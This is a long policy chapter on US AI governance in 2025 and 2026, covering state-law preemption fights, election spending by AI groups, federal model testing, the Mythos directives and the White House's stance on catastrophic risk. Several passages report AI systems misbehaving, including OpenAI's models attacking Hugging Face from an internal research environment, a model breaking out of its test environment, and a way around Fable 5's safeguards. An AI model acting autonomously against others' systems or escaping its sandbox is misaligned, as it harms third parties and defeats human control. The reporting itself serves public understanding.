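In May 2025, before most state AI laws existed, House Republicans added a moratorium on them to Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted laws that treated AI the same as everything else, such as fraud laws, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. It didn't create any federal rules to replace those it would have suspended.

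The House passed the bill, including the moratorium, by a single vote on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had. The moratorium was to last ten years, which is a long time in AI; OpenAI was founded less than ten years before the vote.

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill but excludes provisions that don't directly affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Under his first version, states that enforced AI laws risked losing their share of a $42 billion programme for broadband internet. He later limited the condition to states that took money from a new $500 million fund, although critics thought the wording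 could still apply to the broadband grants.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a particular reason to resist because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety, people's voices and likenesses, and deceptive business practices. But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups feared that companies would use this phrase to challenge almost any law that cost them money. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

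She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for deletion once he knew he had lost. The collapse of the compromise is better evidence of how unpopular the moratorium was. The compromise shortened the moratorium and added exceptions, but its Republican co-author still abandoned it within two days.

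In November, Republican leaders again sought support for language that would preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly asked for one federal standard instead of 50 state standards, but the leaders left preemption out of the bill because they did not have the votes.

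### The December order

On December 11, 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he accuses Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and pursues the same goal as the failed moratorium by other means.

The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome ones. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to the broadband money left over after paying for the networks themselves, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants. The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety, data-centre sites and the government's own use of AI. Concerns about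 child safety had helped to defeat the moratorium six months earlier.

Under *Medellín v. Texas*, a president can't cancel a state law by order. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that by June, states were "increasingly" regulating AI.

The task force's first target was Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law that addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions about things like jobs and loans. Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. The government argued that a company could only prevent unequal outcomes by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal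 protection.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled. The new law drops most of the duties the lawsuit challenged and takes effect in January 2027. Companies must tell people when AI is used to make an important decision about them and explain a bad result within 30 days. The administration got much of what it wanted, but the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Polis, a Democrat, had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already delayed it under pressure from business. Addicting Info reports that a dispute over what is left of the law continues in court.

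The Federal Trade Commission tried another way to override state AI laws in July, when it asked for comments on a draft policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the draft, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission reasons that if a state makes a developer change a model's accurate answers, the model will mislead people, so the developer can't obey both the state law and the federal ban on deceiving customers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

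Even if courts accepted this theory, it would have little effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because publishing a safety plan doesn't change a model's answers. Opponents of those laws could instead argue that compulsory disclosure violates free speech, or that California is regulating the whole country's commerce. The second argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

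Private pressure from the administration helped stop at least one state bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a transparency law for frontier developers. The administration sent the state senate a letter calling the bill "unfixable", and it failed there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia then unseated a state senator. He attacked spending by AI companies' political groups during his campaign, and he plans to continue working on AI.

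### One rule or fifty

The best argument for a national rule is that developers normally release the same model everywhere and can't easily train a separate one for each state, so a strict rule in one large state can become the rule for the country. California has about 12% of the American population, and people in other states can't vote out its legislators. The federal government also has expertise that states lack. For example, testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon depends on secrets that state officials aren't allowed to see.

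The other common complaint is that companies face a "patchwork" of different rules. How much this matters depends on how the rules differ. If California requires an incident report within 15 days and New York requires one within 72 hours, a company can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. Adding a third state would mostly mean filing another form. But if one state requires a company to publish the details of a test and another forbids it because the details could help a terrorist, no company can obey both. The frontier laws passed so far are closely alike, so for frontier developers the patchwork is still more a predicted problem than a current one. Startups that sell hiring or lending software have a stronger complaint, because laws on automated decisions differ more.

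The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, proposes a federal framework that treats child safety and transparency as legitimate protections but excludes "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads the effort in the House, wants national rules for the largest developers. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, these proposals would replace state laws with federal rules.

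Supporters of state action note that Congress has never passed a general privacy law, although California passed one in 2018. Congress has also done little about AI, apart from a 2025 law against publishing fake sexual images. They argue that waiting for a federal rule at some unknown date would leave people without protection that states could provide now. States can also learn from one another's mistakes. California dropped the parts of SB 1047 that alarmed its governor, New York adopted much of the resulting law, and Colorado rewrote a law that businesses said they could not follow.

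Verdon and bayeslord argue for variety and against central control. Applied to government, that argument favours 50 legislatures over one Congress. An accelerationist can reply that the real aim is less control at any level, and that 50 regulators are worse than one if each can slow down the whole country. That position is coherent, but it is an argument against regulation and gives no special reason to trust Washington.

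Existential-risk researchers see state laws mostly as a substitute for federal law. States can collect information and protect employees who report dangers, which would make a later federal law better informed, but they can't negotiate with China, track the world's advanced chips or run classified tests. A researcher who thinks the danger is high should therefore accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it is strong, and reject it if it is weak.

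### An alliance across the parties

The moratorium's supporters included Sacks, a16z and much of the technology industry. Its opponents otherwise agreed on little. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. In June, 17 Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Many governors did not object to AI but did not want Congress to override laws their own legislatures had passed. Parents and child-safety groups wanted to hold chatbot companies responsible for harm to teenagers.

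The populist right gave this alliance much of its influence in Republican offices. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against the moratorium on his *War Room* programme. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had spent years attacking large technology companies, also opposed it. In September 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems to the Energy Department for testing before release, a stricter rule than anything in SB 53.

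Hawley and Bannon worry about jobs, children and the power of a few billionaires, but they also object to e/acc's philosophy more directly than most critics on the left do. Hawley told a conservative conference that month that the technology industry's transhumanist ambitions could not coexist with American values. A religious conservative may find Verdon's calm about the end of unmodified humans a better reason to regulate AI than any estimate of extinction risk.

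The alliance is strongest when it is blocking something. Rules for chatbots can satisfy a child-safety group, the right to make his own laws can satisfy a governor, and fewer data centres can satisfy a populist, but none of these would do much about a misaligned superintelligence. The exceptions in the December order were an attempt to divide the alliance by satisfying some of its members. The same approach could work in Congress too, if a federal bill protects children and leaves states little power over frontier models.

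### Money on both sides

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, supporters of light regulation set up a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network, Leading the Future, had $100 million and would back politicians of both parties in line with Sacks's approach to regulation. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

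Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026 (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' political spending, reports $75.1 million in the network's PACs. Part of the difference may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

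The rival network, Public First, began a few months later and supports stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. According to a statement quoted by WYSU (2026), the nonprofit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Dario Amodei gave Public First another $1 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. The condition has limited effect because a gift that pays for lobbying frees other donations for campaigns.

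Sacks's charge that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactured fear of AI is partly about this kind of funding. Besides safety research, Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and pays their salaries. A legislator's adviser on AI might therefore be paid with money from people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and it is fair to want that known.

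The charge doesn't fit the fight over state laws very well. Republican governors defended their own powers without being paid by Open Philanthropy to do so. The safety side's campaign money also came from donors with other interests, including Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. Andreessen's side already had a $100 million fund when Sacks made the accusation in November 2025, so if large donations discredit a cause, they discredit both sides.

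### What the money bought

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that the network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of June 2026, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of everything the two groups spent in primaries.

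Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had opposed Bores, and Public First had spent even more supporting him. A safety advocate quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said Leading the Future did not celebrate the result because it knew it had not caused it. He is not a neutral source, but both sides spent so much that it is hard to say what effect either had.

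Neither network had much reason to talk about AI. In a Texas primary, a Leading the Future group paid about $372,000 for an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won, but Congress could not tell from his win what voters in his district thought of state AI laws.

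In the November general election, AI groups mostly avoided close contests. These are the main races in which their money met real opposition:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future groups for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, $612,000 from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
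| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |

Most of these figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, which gives a lower figure for the South Carolina spending, nearly $4.1 million. White also lists several losses by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, including the Michigan Senate race, on which it spent more than $1 million. On the other side, Tomorrow Together, which supports AI and data-centre regulation, won all six races it entered, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

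These results are weaker evidence about AI than either side would like. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and flipped at least seven Senate seats (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so a group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose whatever it said about AI. Public First backed a losing Republican in Alabama and successfully opposed one in Colorado, and both results fit the national swing. Similarly, White writes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups boast of winning 92% of their races, but they gave money in many races that their candidates were always going to win.

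### What voters wanted

According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about the centres also helped Democratic candidates. The opponent who beat Graham in South Carolina had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The question also combines AI with data centres, and the voters who oppose a data centre because of electricity bills or noise may not be the ones who fear superintelligence.

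Polls had favoured AI regulation for some time. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. That spring, YouGov found 57% against the proposed moratorium and 19% for it, in a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the idea. A sponsor can choose favourable wording, and few people had heard of the moratorium, but a 38-point gap is hard to explain by wording alone. Accelerationists who appeal to voters need to change people's minds as well as mobilise those who already agree.

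Voter resistance is a political problem for accelerationists, but it doesn't make them wrong. Voters also resisted nuclear power, and Andreessen would say that people died as a result. The AI industry seems to have noticed the resistance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

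### What Congress might do

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law in June 2026. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

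Their second attempt, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23. Its requirements vary with developer size and include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would bar states from putting new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts proposal. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

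After the election Trahan changed her position. On November 19 she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and override only state laws that protected people less. The federal minimum wage works the same way. A floor would please states with ambitious laws but would not give companies the single rule they want. Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a law that requires an outside audit is harder to compare with one that requires a developer to publish its own tests.

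Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, possibly with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign it. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might have 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even then they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, and someone will have to introduce it again.

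## Federal testing of AI models and the White House on catastrophic risk

Congress has never required developers to show frontier models to the government before releasing them. Federal testing therefore depends on agreements between companies and the executive branch, and the Trump administration has been free to expand, neglect or end it. The administration's record on testing shows how much of its hands-off 2025 policy it kept once AI models became good at hacking.

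### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidance and tests were voluntary, so it had never had the power to limit innovators.

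CAISI kept both of those jobs and its place inside NIST. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He left out a model's ability to evade human control, which Biden's order had also listed. His statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in foreign adversaries' AI systems. He also gave CAISI the new tasks of comparing American AI with its foreign rivals and opposing burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

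The agreements with laboratories survived too. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public information about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to fit the action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall had just replaced Collin Burns as CAISI's director. Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job after four days.

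### Mythos

Officials began to take testing more seriously because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic revealed that the model was extremely good at finding flaws in existing software. Criminals and foreign spies could use it to find ways into other people's systems. Anthropic and the administration initially tried to limit who could use Mythos. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that experts soon saw that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would before long. Restricting Mythos could therefore only give governments, banks and utilities time to repair their systems.

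The administration could accept this danger much more easily than the risk of human extinction. Officials could watch a model find a flaw, and they did not need a theory about the model's goals because they feared human attackers. The danger also fit the category of "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick had told CAISI to study a year earlier.

On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to create a working group that could oversee testing of AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). Later that month some of Trump's own supporters, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies, urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

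### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

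Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*). One official complained that Sacks, who no longer ran AI policy at the White House, had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the AI executive order. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. An anonymous source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

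The industry was divided over the order. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported it, and that opponents succeeded by appealing to accelerationist officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks of frontier models seriously and wanted Trump to sign. Most of this comes from anonymous sources who had taken sides, so it is hard to know which call mattered most, or whether Trump needed much persuading.

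Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give officials access up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and according to its text, the draft did not authorise any form of licensing.

Sacks and others in the industry feared that the voluntary review would become a licence in practice. That could happen without a new law. Once the largest developers took part, banks and government agencies might refuse to buy a model that officials had not examined, and a court might treat a developer that skipped the review as careless. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, and that officials who help choose which companies get early access can favour some over others. CAISI might also struggle to keep up. Developers had recently released six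 models in three months, so with 90-day reviews it could have been reviewing all six at once.

Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought these drawbacks were worth accepting. They argued that officials would want to see powerful models with or without an agreed procedure, and that without one they would get access through private deals on terms that varied by case. They quoted Dean Ball, the action plan's main drafter, who had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". They also expected the government to overreact if a serious attack came before it had a process for dealing with one.

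### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, this time in private (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the draft that had leaked in May. The important change cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The callers had therefore won a 12-day delay and a much shorter review, but they had not ended the scheme.

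The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), places duties only on federal agencies:

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| Section 2 | Tells agencies to protect military and civilian government systems from cyberattacks, and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws |
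| Section 3(a) | Creates classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered" |
| Section 3(b) | Tells agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early use |
| Section 3(c) | Says that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models |
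| Section 4 | Tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners then get their own period of early access, so more than a month could pass between the first government test and the public launch. The delay matters to people who think the American lead is small. A week after the signing, Sacks said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "an FDA for AI" could lose the race. However, a month of testing would not necessarily shorten that lead by a month.

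Section 3(c) protects companies less than it seems to, because it stops officials from using section 3 to justify a licence but leaves their powers under other laws intact. Section 4 also has a gap, because the main federal law against hacking punishes intentional access, and it is unclear how a prosecutor would apply it to an attack that no person ordered, like the one on Hugging Face the following month.

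The order does not mention loss of control. Its tests measure whether a model can hack, not whether it would do so without permission. Two equally skilled models would get the same score even if one stayed inside its test environment and the other broke out. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment, to AI security, which is about threats such as cyberattacks.

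A presidential memorandum of June 5 came a little closer to addressing alignment. It says that AI systems adopted by national security agencies should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But it covers only those systems, and its main purpose is to get the agencies to adopt AI faster.

### The models held back in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to issue Anthropic a directive barring every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it complied by switching both models off for all customers.

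Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported one, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company the same way. The company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

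The government published neither the directive nor its reasons, so the public had mainly Anthropic's account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one as broad as this.

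The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the sequence as "recurring flip-flopping". In return, Anthropic agreed to conditions that officials set by letter. It would work with the government on security protocols for these and future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if the company broke its commitments.

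By then the White House had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Cybersecurity Dive).

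CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to the public on July 9. When a source described this as a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), on the lifting of the restrictions). The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Semafor called the new reviews "nominally voluntary".

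Companies did end up waiting for officials, as Sacks had feared, and this happened through improvised decisions without a licensing law, as Frazier and Rozenshtein had said it could. Trump had signed the order by then, but the agencies had until August to write the framework, so there was no agreed procedure to follow.

Some people suspected that the directive was aimed at Anthropic for other reasons. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating it a "supply chain risk". Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that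 an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law a month later. The June directive is weaker evidence of a grudge, because within two weeks the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a comparable model, although this was a request and not an order.

### The August framework

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials reviewed the final version with invited companies on August 4 but decided not to publish it, so what the public knows about it comes from people who attended the meetings.

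According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers' models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could access them and detailed records of everyone who did. Several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in each review.

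That exclusion follows the action plan, which encouraged open models, but it is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters most for open models because nobody can recall published weights. The best open models have trailed the closed ones, so the gap in testing is less urgent for now.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models is more accurate than testing early versions, but it happens too late to catch a model that does damage while still inside the laboratory. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face from an internal research environment. Existential-risk researchers also expect the most capable systems to appear first inside laboratories.

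The framework's secrecy also drew complaints. Officials have a reason to keep the tests classified, because a published benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, but that is a much weaker reason to hide who must take part, what happens to their data or how officials choose trusted partners. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that the government might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". On September 9, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

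The government narrowed the role of Gold Eagle, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, almost as soon as it began. According to Faegre Drinker, a government fact sheet of August 14 limited the clearinghouse to sorting reports, removing duplicates and passing the rest to an existing system. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress for money to run Gold Eagle.

### The September dispute

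After the Hugging Face attack, Trump seemed willing to go further. On July 29 he said, "We're looking at controls," and described AI as "freewheeling a little bit", but he did not want to restrict companies so much that China overtook them (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). Less than seven weeks later, he called the worst fears about AI a hoax.

The argument in September began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026) summarises his posts on X, in which he said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened their language in public. He also said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger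 but thought less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down.

Outsiders can't check what Coxon's colleagues said in private. But the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, so some of their employees may well have been more alarmed than the laboratories' press releases suggested. Coxon thought the summer's incidents had made it more realistic for American laboratories to agree to slow down. He suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

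On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend that slowing down was worth it. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, and he asked the government to help with international coordination.

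Trump responded on Monday in a series of posts, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and blaming a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a podcast interview, and the two agreed there was too much alarm. Musk, whose call in May had preceded the cancelled signing, was now among the technology leaders asking for more government oversight.

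Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge a year earlier that Anthropic wanted rules because it would profit from them. If Trump was right that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them, the executives' support for regulation is stronger evidence that they meant what they said.

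Other officials denounced effective altruism, most visibly in the Defense Department's slogan that week. Blaming the movement let them treat the warnings as the beliefs of a small group, but the attack that Amodei cited had happened regardless of anyone's philosophy.

In the same posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, presumably by restricting its models in June. He rejected binding rules and the idea that AI might take over, but he kept the right to intervene when he thought it necessary, so he was not defending a free market in AI. Andreessen and Sacks have good reason to dislike that combination, since no published criteria limited what officials could do.

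### From October to December

At the start of October, within three weeks of the hoax posts, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI czar. Clayton would also head a White House "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The group had 120 days, until about the end of January 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government was responsible for. Clayton said Trump wanted the country to "stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put Americans' interests first, in a statement quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026).

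Clayton came to the job from the intelligence agencies, which assess threats, whereas Sacks had come from venture capital. The choice of Clayton fits an administration that had come to see frontier models partly as weapons. It doesn't mean that he shares the fears of existential-risk researchers, and he will report to a president who has already called the largest of those fears a hoax.

It also remained unclear who would settle disagreements among the departments. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months while she was chief of staff. After she left that post, the White House was trying to fill the gap. Bessent's allies and the accelerationists had disagreed in May over whether to have even a voluntary process, and the secret framework had not ended that argument.

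The FTC instead investigated companies after safety incidents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about incidents and safeguards, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Under the 2025 action plan, officials were supposed to make sure that FTC investigations did not burden AI innovation. Accelerationists' recommendations are closer to an inquiry after an incident than to a licence, because an inquiry punishes deception without requiring companies to get permission to release a model. But the government can learn little from such an inquiry about a danger that has not yet appeared.

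### What changed in practice

The federal government examined more models in 2026 than it had under Biden and interfered more with their release, although it required less information.

| | Under Biden's order, early January 2025 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Developers with testing agreements | Two | Two | At least five |
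| Government action to restrict a model's use or release | None | None | Against Anthropic by order and OpenAI by request |
| Loss of control among the dangers to test for | Yes | No | No |
| Test for which models count | Public | None | Classified |

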